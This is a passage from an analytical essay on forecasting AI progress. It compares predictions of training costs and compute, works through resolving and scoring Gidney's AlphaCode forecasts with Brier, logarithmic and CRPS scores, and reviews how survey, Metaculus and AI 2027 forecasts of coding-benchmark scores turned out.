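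Two earlier forecasts can be compared with this trend. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy assumed that the most expensive training run would cost \$1 billion by 2025. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median forecast of \$35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024. About 30 of the 80 superforecasters in the tournament answered the question.

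The superforecasters' forecast of \$35 million was out of date within a year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared both forecasts with an Epoch AI estimate for the most expensive training run. By July 2023, that run's estimated cost was above \$35 million but less than a tenth of Cotra's \$1 billion, which puts it between \$35 million and \$100 million. If it grew 2.4-fold a year, the cost would reach \$84 million to \$240 million in 2024 and \$200 million to \$580 million in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost roughly half a billion dollars.

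On these figures, Cotra's forecast was about two times too high, and the superforecasters' forecasts were two to seven times too low. Cotra's conservative figure of \$300 million was too low by less than a factor of two. In 2022 she lowered her probability of a \$1 billion run by 2025, which was a move in the right direction. But she expected that the developer of the most expensive run would never release the model, and that the run would cost two to eight times as much as the largest public one. If such a run existed in 2025, her original figure may have been right or even too low, but outsiders can't tell. The tournament's question also counted unreleased models, but its forecasters didn't mention them in their reasoning.

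The superforecasters' larger error was the growth rate they assumed. According to Hadshar, many of them estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. That can work for a quantity that grows by a few per cent a year, but for training cost, an outdated starting point and a small multiplier both make the forecast too low.

| Source of the growth rate | Doubling time | \$100 million after a year |
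|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | 8.4 years | \$109 million |
| Cotra, 2025–2040 | 2 years | \$141 million |
| Epoch AI, from 2016 | 9.5 months | \$240 million |
| Analysis cited by Hadshar | about 6 months | \$400 million |
| OpenAI's 2018 post | 3.6 months | \$1 billion |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the first two, because they average growth over decades in which it has to slow down. Cotra expected spending to reach a limit of 1% of a large economy's output. OpenAI's trend in the last row measured operations rather than dollars and came from a few exceptional years. A forecaster in 2018 who extended it as a trend in spending would have overshot far more than Cotra did. For a single year ahead, the trend since 2016 is the best starting point, with a range wide enough to include both no growth and a fivefold jump, because only a few companies can set the record and one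 cancelled or postponed run can decide the outcome.

Forecasts of training compute differ more than forecasts of spending because they also depend on how much computation a dollar buys. The superforecasters expected about $7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar in 2024, while Cotra's updated figure for 2025 was $3.8 \times 10^{18}$. Their spending forecasts differ 29-fold, but the implied training runs, $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, differ about 155-fold. Much of the difference in FLOP per dollar arises because the tournament asked about a chip's retail price on release, while Cotra allowed for large buyers paying two to three times less. Epoch AI's estimate in 2023 indicated that both FLOP-per-dollar figures were already too low.

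Cotra and the superforecasters also expected methods to improve slowly. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given capability would halve every two to three and a half years, though she noted that she had spent very little time on this number. The superforecasters' answers implied a halving every 1.6 years for the narrower task of classifying images. An Epoch AI analysis from December 2022 found that the compute needed for that task had been halving about every nine months. A 3-fold yearly fall means a halving every seven and a half months, and a 6-fold fall means a halving every four and a half months. By nearly all of the later estimates, both forecasts were therefore too slow for the years since, although Cotra's runs to 2100 and could still prove right on average.

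### Training more to sample less

A developer can often reach the same score with a small model that makes many attempts or a large one that makes few. In AlphaCode's published results without clustering, the 1-billion-parameter version solved 24.2% of the validation problems with a million programs per problem. The 9-billion-parameter version reached the same score with about 23,000 per problem, a figure obtained by interpolation. The table counts the encoder and decoder separately, as in the estimate of AlphaCode's cost, and leaves out fine-tuning.

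| | 1-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Programs per problem | 1,000,000 | 23,000 |
| Inference compute per attempted problem | $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP | $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP |
| Total for 117 problems | $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Total for 100,000 problems | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $5.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |

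The larger model takes 16 times as much compute to train but almost six times less to run on each problem. The number of problems at which the two totals are equal is the extra training compute divided by the saving per problem:

$$\frac{2.4\times10^{22} - 1.5\times10^{21}}{1.9\times10^{18} - 3.4\times10^{17}} \approx 14{,}000.$$

A team that only wants to score 24.2% on the 117 validation problems should train the small model and generate a million programs per problem, while a company that expects customers to bring more than about 14,000 problems should train the large one. The score is the same either way, but the choice affects which of Gidney's two cost predictions looks better.

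Using more compute for training doesn't always reduce the compute needed for sampling. Moving from 9 to 41 billion parameters took almost four times as much training compute but didn't reduce the sampling compute needed to score 30.1%.

With reasoning models, a developer can also use a smaller model and let it think for longer. A question about training cost should therefore limit inference compute per problem, for instance to what last year's system used. Without a limit, a team can beat last year's score with a cheaper training run by spending much more on each answer. A forecast of lower training cost would then come true even if the system as a whole had become less efficient.

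## Resolving and scoring a forecast: the AlphaCode case

To score the probabilities in Gidney's forecast, someone must first collect the results that appeared before the deadline and decide whether each of the three predictions came true. On the strict reading, which follows the three rewritten questions, DeepMind had until 28 February 2023 to publish a better system. One looser reading extends the deadline to the end of 2023, and another keeps the February deadline but counts any developer's system.

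### Results by February 2023

On the strict reading, the first prediction failed, because DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a better AlphaCode within the year. When the original appeared in *Science* in December 2022, DeepMind (2022) reported the same rank, in the top 54%. The second and third predictions also fail if they require a higher success rate, as Gidney's wording suggests. If they apply only once the success rate has risen, they are void.

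Other developers did report progress, but on APPS, the older set of 10,000 problems. *CodeRL* (2022) describes a system that uses a second model, the critic, to guide its sampling. With 1,000 programs and five submissions per problem, the system solved 12.6% of APPS. Li and colleagues had tested the 1-billion-parameter AlphaCode on the same benchmark with 50,000 programs and five submissions per problem. Their results for the three difficulty levels average 11.4%, weighted by the number of problems in each.

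CodeRL very probably used less inference compute too. Its base model had 770 million parameters, according to *RLTF* (2023), so the critic would have had to increase the compute per program about 70-fold to cancel the saving. Training probably took less compute as well, unless the base model had processed more than roughly 300 billion tokens.

All three predictions therefore look true if a system from any group counts, but CodeRL had beaten only a small, incomplete version of AlphaCode. Li and colleagues had left out clustering, difficulty ratings and topic tags because APPS lacks some of the information the full method needs.

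Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, reported a larger gain on the hardest APPS problems, to 25.5% from a previous best of 14.5%. GPT-3 writes a plan, and Codex turns it into descriptions of separate functions and writes several versions of each. Ordinary software then tests combinations of these versions. Sixteen versions of each of three functions give 4,096 possible programs, but the model generates only as much text as it would for 16 complete programs.

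Parsel shows again why a count of programs is a poor measure of compute. It used the equivalent of 128 complete programs per problem to reach 25.5%. Zelikman and colleagues estimate that each program took on the order of a petaFLOP ($10^{15}$ operations), or about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per problem. The small AlphaCode's 50,000 programs took about $10^{17}$ FLOP. These estimates are too rough to show which system used less compute.

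A resolver would also have to check the date of the 25.5% figure. The paper first appeared in December 2022, but its current text includes results for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The resolver would therefore need the first version to see what Zelikman and colleagues had reported before the deadline.

### GPT-4's contest results

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones, or 33% overall. Comparing this with AlphaCode's 29.6% does not show that the success rate rose, because the two systems attempted different problems. The 33% also depends on how many easy problems OpenAI included.

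Codeforces allows a closer comparison, and GPT-4 did much worse there than AlphaCode. OpenAI gave GPT-4 ten attempts per problem and estimated its rating at 392, below the 5th percentile. Li and colleagues had estimated 1,238 for AlphaCode. Under an Elo-style system, that gap implies odds of about 130 to 1 in AlphaCode's favour. AlphaCode also had ten submissions, but it selected them from a very large number of programs. GPT-4's results therefore don't fulfil the first prediction, even with a later deadline.

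### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaCode's successor, AlphaCode 2, on 6 December 2023, 22 months after Gidney's comment. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that still generates, filters and clusters programs, but with a much stronger model based on Gemini Pro, Google's general-purpose language model. The team fine-tuned Gemini Pro on about 15,000 contest problems with 30 million human-written programs, then briefly on a different, higher-quality dataset. They varied the training settings to produce a family of models, which makes the generated programs more diverse.

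For each new problem, these models write up to a million programs, all in C++. The example tests eliminate about 95% of them, leaving an average of 50,000, whereas they eliminated 99% of AlphaCode's programs. The system groups the remaining programs by behaviour and keeps the ten largest clusters. AlphaCode had no good way to choose within a cluster. AlphaCode 2 uses a scoring model, a second fine-tuned Gemini Pro, to estimate how likely each program is to be correct, and submits the highest-scoring one from each cluster.

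Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests. AlphaCode solved 25% (about 19 problems) and AlphaCode 2 solved 43% (about 33), a difference that is unlikely to be luck. Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaCode did better than 46% of contestants on average, and AlphaCode 2 did better than 85%.

AlphaCode's 25% is lower than either of its 2022 scores because it was tested on different problems. The rewritten first question accepts a different set of contest problems if DeepMind ran both systems on it. AlphaCode 2 meets the conditions, apart from the deadline and a doubt about training data.

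#### The dispute about contamination

Codeforces users raised that doubt as soon as the report came out. Google had demonstrated AlphaCode 2 on a problem that very few contestants had solved. Users noticed that the model's program closely resembled the official solution, which had been online for months, while contestants' programs varied much more. They suspected that the model had seen the answer in training.

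Members of the AlphaCode team replied that the fine-tuning data ended before the contest and that a search of Gemini's training data had found neither the problem nor its solution. They added that Gemini couldn't solve the problem before fine-tuning, and that the similar programs all came from one cluster, so they were likely to resemble one another. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on, a far higher share than in the test contests.

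The last point is good evidence against widespread contamination, though it can't exclude a few leaked problems. Entering the system in live contests, as the users proposed, would have been more convincing than a search that outsiders can't repeat. The dispute hardly affects the first prediction, however. Removing the demonstration problem leaves AlphaCode 2 with about 32 of 76, or 42%. Contamination would have to account for at least 14 of its 33 solutions to erase the lead over AlphaCode. The first prediction came true if it is read as giving DeepMind until the end of 2023.

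### Compute to match the old score and compute for the new one

Google DeepMind found that AlphaCode 2 needs only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode with a million, and calls the newer system "over 10000× more sample efficient". In February 2022, Alexander Kruel, a commenter on Aaronson's post, had expected something like this. He pointed out that language models much larger than AlphaCode already existed and that scaling laws suggested they could be far more sample-efficient.

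This figure is for matching the old score. To reach 43%, AlphaCode 2 generated a million programs per problem, as many as AlphaCode. The report doesn't give Gemini Pro's size, so a resolver can't use it to convert these counts into FLOP. But they can calculate how many times more compute than AlphaCode each program would have to use for the saving to disappear. The table leaves out clustering and the scoring model, which is run on at most about a twentieth of the programs.

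| Comparison | AlphaCode's programs | AlphaCode 2's programs | Compute fell if an AlphaCode 2 program took less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the old 25% | 1,000,000 | about 100 | 10,000 times as much |
| New score, per solved problem | 4.0 million | 2.3 million | 1.7 times as much |
| New score, per attempted problem | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | the same |
| New score against AlphaCode's 29.6% run, per attempted problem | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | a tenth as much |

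The compute needed to reach the old score almost certainly fell. Otherwise, the new model would have to use 10,000 times as much compute per program as AlphaCode's, which would require about 400 trillion parameters. For the 43% run, there isn't enough public information to settle the question by any of the three measures.

Gidney's wording falls between these cases. He predicted a larger proportion of problems with less effort, so matching 25% isn't enough, but his comment doesn't require the system's highest possible score. AlphaCode 2's success rate rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs, gaining 18 points between 100 programs and a million, or about 4.5 per tenfold increase. With 1,000 programs it should therefore solve about 29%, which is more than AlphaCode's 25% with a thousandth of the programs. The second prediction is true if smaller runs count, for compute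 per attempted problem as well as per solved problem, but it can't be resolved if only the headline run counts.

Google DeepMind says that AlphaCode 2 requires a lot of trial and error and "remains too costly to operate at scale". This is compatible with a large gain in efficiency, because the developers used the gain to raise the score instead of lowering the cost.

### The missing training cost

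The third prediction cannot be resolved for AlphaCode 2 because the report gives neither Gemini Pro's training compute nor the model size and token count needed to estimate it. The question is therefore void under the rewritten rules.

The question would probably have resolved no. AlphaCode took about $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train, and even a model with 10 billion parameters exceeds that after training on 1.5 trillion tokens. Google built Gemini Pro for general use and very probably used more compute to train it. If only the fine-tuning compute counted, the question might well have resolved yes.

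| Reading | Higher success rate (90%) | Less compute per problem (70%) | Lower training cost (55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, by February 2023 | No | No, or void | No, or void |
| Any developer, by February 2023 | Yes, against a small AlphaCode on APPS | Very probably yes | Probably yes |
| DeepMind, by the end of 2023 | Yes | Yes with fewer programs; unresolvable for the 43% run | Unresolvable, probably no |

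### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Lower is better. If all three predictions came true, Gidney's score would be

$$\frac{(0.90-1)^2 + (0.70-1)^2 + (0.55-1)^2}{3} \approx 0.101.$$

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The table shows how Gidney's score depends on the outcomes.

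| First, second and third prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| True, true, void | 0.050 |
| True, true, true | 0.101 |
| True, true, false | 0.134 |
| True, false, false | 0.268 |
| False, false, false | 0.534 |
| False, void, void | 0.810 |

On the reading that gives DeepMind until the end of 2023 and allows fewer programs, the missing training cost has little effect on the score, which is 0.101 if the cost fell and 0.134 if it rose. The two scores are close because the forecaster's probability of 55% is near 50%.

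A useful property of the Brier score is that exaggerating doesn't pay. If an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

### The logarithmic score and calibration

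The logarithmic score is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. The score for each question is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If all three of Gidney's predictions came true, the scores are 0.105, 0.357 and 0.598, an average of 0.353. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693.

Under the logarithmic rule, a failed 90% prediction scores 2.30 and a failed 99% prediction scores 4.61, twice as much. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98. A failed 100% prediction has an infinite logarithmic score, so a forecaster shouldn't assign 100% to any outcome that a faulty test or a late correction could reverse.

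The logarithmic score also suits chains of related predictions. If each of Gidney's probabilities assumes that the earlier predictions came true, multiplying them gives a 35% probability that all three come true. The negative logarithm of 35% equals the sum of the three separate scores, so adding the scores doesn't count any part of the outcome twice.

Calibration means that events happen as often as the forecaster says. Of 40 events given a 70% chance, about 28 should happen. If only 18 do, the forecaster is probably overconfident. Luck alone often moves the count by three in either direction, and sometimes by six. Gidney made only one forecast at each of three probability levels, so his record can't show whether he is well calibrated.

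Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If half of all benchmark questions resolve yes, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a likely gain from an unlikely one. A forecaster who is calibrated and can also tell them apart gets better Brier and logarithmic scores.

### What three related forecasts can show

Three results are too few to separate a skilled forecaster from a lucky one, though they can expose a gross error, such as a 99% prediction that fails. If Gidney's probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, his expected Brier score would be 0.18, only 0.07 better than always saying 50%. Luck would typically move his average score by 0.10. He would need nearly 30 independent questions with a similar mix of probabilities for his expected advantage to be twice the typical effect of luck.

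His predictions also aren't independent, because the results of one new system can settle all of them. This makes a good score on all three weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Suppose each event has a 50% chance, and someone who knows nothing predicts yes three times. All three guesses come true 12.5% of the time if the events are independent, but 50% of the time if they always occur together.

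### Scoring a numeric range

A range forecast needs a score that takes into account both how close it was and how wide. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does this. If $F(y)$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of $y$ or less, and $x$ is the actual result, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(y) - \mathbf{1}[y \ge x]\big)^2\, dy,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y \ge x]$ is 1 if $y$ is at least $x$ and 0 otherwise. This amounts to asking a yes/no question at every possible threshold and adding up the Brier scores. For a success rate the result is in percentage points, and lower is better.

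Suppose three people had forecast AlphaCode 2's success rate, which turned out to be 43%. The first considered every value between 30% and 50% equally likely and gets a CRPS of 2.1 points. The second claimed to know nothing, spread the probability evenly from 0% to 100%, and gets 8.8. The third was confident that the rate would be between 30% and 34% and gets 10.3, a worse score than the second person's. For a forecast given as a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

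A forecaster should score estimates of compute and training cost on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate ten times too high gets the same score as one ten times too low. On a linear scale, the overestimate would get a far worse score.

### Simple rivals

A score of 2.1 points is hard to interpret without a crude method's score for comparison. The simplest such method is to forecast no change. For AlphaCode 2's contests, that forecast would be AlphaCode's 25%, which is 18 points too low. AlphaCode's earlier scores came from different problems, so the resolver has to use its score on these same problems, which nobody knew in 2022.

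A harder baseline to beat is a forecast that the last gain will repeat. Li and colleagues report that, on the hardest APPS problems, Codex solved 3.08% with five submissions chosen from 1,000 programs, and the small AlphaCode model solved 7.75% with five chosen from 50,000. Adding that gain of 0.97 logits to AlphaCode's 25% gives 47%, which is 4 points above the actual 43%. This closeness is partly luck, because the gain comes from another benchmark and AlphaCode used 50 times as many programs as Codex. Still, the baseline would have beaten a forecast of 35%, even one based on careful study of the field.

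Forecasts on yes/no questions also need a rival forecast for comparison, and one that gives 50% to everything is often too easy to beat. Records on active benchmarks nearly always rise within a year or two, so a simple rival might give 95% to the first prediction and 50% to each of the others. If only the third failed, this rival would have a Brier score of 0.168, compared with Gidney's 0.134. The rival would do slightly better on the first and third predictions. Gidney's advantage would come entirely from the second, to which he gave 70% and the rival gave 50%.

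### Errors in looking back

The easiest mistake is to choose how to read a forecast after seeing the results. Gidney's three probabilities give a Brier score anywhere from 0.05 to 0.81, depending on the reading. An admirer can point to AlphaCode 2's 10,000-fold gain, while a critic can insist on February 2023. The strict questions don't settle which reading is right, because they were also written after the outcome. If nobody fixed the rules beforehand, the resolver should publish the score under each reasonable reading or ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to choose one.

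A flexible deadline also tempts people to keep looking until they find a suitable result. *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* appeared in January 2024, weeks after even the loose deadline. It reports that GPT-4 solved 29% of the CodeContests test problems with five submissions and about 100 model calls per problem, and compares this with 28% for AlphaCode with 100,000 programs. The 28% is AlphaCode's score without clustering. With clustering it scored 29.6%, so AlphaCodium falls just short of the second prediction's threshold, although it would seem to confirm the prediction if compared with the lower score.

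The baseline for the validation problems also needs checking. *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* lists AlphaCode's score with 100,000 programs as 24%. Li and colleagues report 24% for 10,000 programs, and for 100,000 they report 28.2% without clustering and 31.8% with it. AlphaCodium's own score of 44% is higher than all of these, but the error could have changed the answer if the scores had been closer, so a resolver should take the baseline from the original paper.

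Dropping unresolved questions can make a forecast look better than it was. Without the training-cost question, Gidney's score on the loose reading improves to 0.05, half of what it would have been with the question included, even if that prediction had come true. He was least certain about training cost, so he could expect his worst score there. A forecast's score should therefore be reported with the number of missing questions and what the score would be under each possible answer. Any rival forecaster should be scored on the same questions, so that neither side benefits from leaving out the hard ones.

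Counting related questions as separate evidence exaggerates how much a record proves. If the scores on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, Gidney's three predictions are worth 1.5. A hundred questions about the same year's models, with the same correlation, are worth barely 2, because one unexpected breakthrough can decide most of them. A forecaster who wants to demonstrate skill should therefore collect predictions over several years and treat each year's questions as a group.

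## How published forecasts of success rates have fared

Gidney made only one prediction about the success rate, which is little evidence of how accurate such predictions usually are. Larger groups have since forecast programming scores a few months to a year or so ahead. AI Digest ran a survey that Epoch AI analysed once the results were in. Metaculus hosted questions for the public and for a student group at Harvard. The scenario AI 2027 included a forecast of a programming score, which its authors graded in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an expert panel's forecasts of scores on very hard contest problems.

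The error in the table is the forecast minus the outcome, so a plus sign means the forecast was too high. All the forecasts except AI 2027's are group medians.

| Forecaster | Date made | Benchmark and deadline | Starting score | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | From December 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
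| AI Digest survey | From December 2024 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| AI Digest survey | From December 2024 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| AI Digest survey | From December 2024 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| AI Digest survey | From December 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| Metaculus | As of 31 December 2024 | SWE-bench (unassisted), end of 2024 | 13.9% when the question opened | 30.9% | 29.4% | +1.5 |
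| Harvard student group | February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 71.7% | 94.2% | 80.9% | +13.3 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 72% | 85% | 74.5% | +10.5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 6.7% | 14% | at least 33% | −19 or worse |

Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath aren't strictly programming benchmarks, but the table includes them because the same people forecast scores on them and on SWE-bench Verified at the same time.

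### The AI Digest survey

The survey had 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else.

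On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points. Assuming that scores would stay where they were just after o3's announcement would have produced an average error of 30 points. Nearly all of the median forecast's advantage came from Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 9 points too low.

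Some respondents expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified because reasoning models seemed well suited to its tasks. Others pointed out that developers optimise for this benchmark, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model. Several also argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve, so they forecast a score close to 90%. Epoch AI considers all these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 80.9%. It doesn't think forecasters as a group should change much because they missed on this benchmark.

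AI Digest's survey form originally gave 55.0%, the score of Amazon's Q Developer Agent, as the record on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI announced o3 with 71.7% while the survey was open, but AI Digest did not update the form until several weeks after releasing the survey. Some people who gave low forecasts were still reasoning from 55%. The outdated figure probably lowered the median forecast, so a fully informed group might have overshot by more than 7 points.

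On Cybench, by contrast, the respondents' forecasts were too low. Only a few dozen explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI sees two likely reasons for the error. Some ignored the existing trend and said that the tasks looked hard. Many also thought that developers would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but Anthropic published one. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, explains on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the 82% comes from Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of 39 tasks, with one of the benchmark's 40 tasks left out. Counting the missing task as a failure would give 80%, still far above the median forecast.

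The forecast for RE-Bench looks almost perfect, but the outcome is uncertain. The benchmark has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. The starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1 by improving on the human solution. By the middle of the year, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the median human expert when both had 32 hours. The final score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher, so the median forecast may have been too low. A few respondents forecast more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, probably without checking whether such a score was possible.

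The combined forecast for FrontierMath was less than a percentage point from the outcome, although few individual forecasts were accurate. The median among people who answered before o3's announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors offset each other when the two groups were combined. A survey that closed a month earlier or opened a month later would have looked much less accurate.

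Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

Of the 684 intervals, 81% contained the outcome, which is almost exactly the intended share. But the intervals cover only five outcomes, so a single surprise can make many of them miss at once. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. The result is still encouraging, since even on Cybench most respondents who gave a range had allowed for a score of 82%.

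#### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two forecasts don't have to go together, because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away if they don't believe the benchmarks measure what matters.

Forecasters who gave early dates for human-level AI were about as accurate as those who gave later dates. On the survey's scoring scale, where individual results ran from about −6 to 2, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group averaged 0.059. This small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The similar accuracy makes sense because higher forecasts did worse on SWE-bench Verified but better on Cybench. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores are therefore little reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI.

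Some forecasters who ranked well overall still overestimated progress on individual benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 on the leaderboard, although he overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, his worst question relative to other forecasters. His colleagues Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 16th and 41st, and both did worst on RE-Bench, where they also overestimated scores. Kokotajlo's overall rank understates how well he did with the information he had, because he answered before o3's announcement and ranked 8th among the 138 people who did the same.

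### Other forecasts for SWE-bench

Of the table's forecasts for any version of SWE-bench, the Metaculus forecast for unassisted SWE-bench in 2024 came closest to the outcome, but it is a weak test of foresight. The question opened on 24 March 2024 and closed on 31 December, and the median of 30.9% is from the close. By then the winning score of 29.4% was almost certainly public, so anyone who looked it up on the last day could have beaten the median. The lower quartile, 29.44%, was almost equal to the outcome, which suggests that many of the 25 forecasters knew the record and were mainly guessing whether a late entry would beat it. Others may have entered a forecast months earlier and never updated it. A fair test would use the median from March, when the record was Devin's 13.86%.

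Ten members of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team forecast the end-of-year success rate on Metaculus between 9 and 17 February 2025, more than ten months ahead. Their median was 94.2%, with half of the probability between 90.5% and 96.9%. The outcome was 80.9%, far below that range. They knew about o3's 71.7%, and repeating that figure would have given a smaller error. The fitted curve that Pimpale and colleagues published the same month was only 6 points too high.

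AI 2027 missed by less, but over a much shorter period. The scenario, published on 3 April 2025, forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, up from 72%. Its authors reported that the best actual score was Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%, so the record rose by 2.5 points instead of 13. They called this progress "surprisingly slow".

The size of AI 2027's error depends on which scores count. In a discussion of wingspan's *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), one commenter proposed counting Anthropic's score of 80.2%, which the model achieved by using extra computation to make several attempts in parallel. That would halve the error to about 5 points. Another commenter put the public leaderboard at about 75.2% on 1 July, slightly above the figure the AI Futures Project used. The scenario didn't specify whether such systems counted.

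The second commenter also forecast a score of 83% by the end of August 2025, by extending the trend in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Those models had scored 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May, which is almost a straight line with a gain of about 3.5 points a month. The record that OpenAI later cited for August was 74.9%, so the forecast was about 8 points too high after three months.

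#### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

In February 2026, the forecasters reviewed their scenario and estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They calculated a pace for each number, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and averaged the results by category so that no one subject would dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far slower than either average, with the record score rising by about a fifth of the expected number of points.

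The forecast did better on METR's 80% time horizon, which had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model. They had accidentally published a graph showing a different trajectory, and the horizon had grown at only 0.66 times that pace. Critics can fairly hold them to the published graph, but the corrected trajectory is a better test of their model.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, later reassessed the scenario and concluded that the world was moving at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. That range covers their predictions as a whole. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified had still missed its deadline, which passed a year before the update.

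#### Forecasts of when a score would be reached

On several questions, forecasters predicted a date instead of a score. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* was late July 2025, with quartiles of February 2025 and September 2026. That median was about a month too late if the leaderboard score of 75.2% counts. If only developers' own announcements count, it was too early, because the record was still 74.9% in August.

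In September 2025, about a year after Metaculus opened a question on when a model would reach 90% on the same benchmark, the median date from its 15 forecasters was 7 January 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% in April 2026, so the forecast was about three months early. An earlier median date on the question, September 2025, was about seven months early. The forecast improved partly because each month without a 90% score ruled out the earliest remaining dates.

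Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% probability that a frontier system would exceed 90% by the end of August 2026. One did so more than four months before the deadline. One correct prediction at 85% is weak evidence of skill, but Khoja avoided the other forecasts' main problem of setting a deadline just before a large jump.

Most of the missed forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were off by a modest amount of time. The record passed 88%, the survey's forecast, less than four months after the deadline. It had passed the Harvard group's 94.2% by July 2026, and it reached AI 2027's 85% about nine months late. All three forecasts would have been useful to someone who mainly wanted to know whether the benchmark would soon be nearly solved.

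### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry and policy experts, and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark built from programming contests and olympiads. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

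GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the experts' median forecast for 2030 about four to five years early. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, well above the experts' median. The institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, because GPT-5.2's score counts even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

A reader's comment below the institute's article makes the jump look smaller. The test set had only 15 hard problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one, for a score of 6.7%, but together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the four older models combined.

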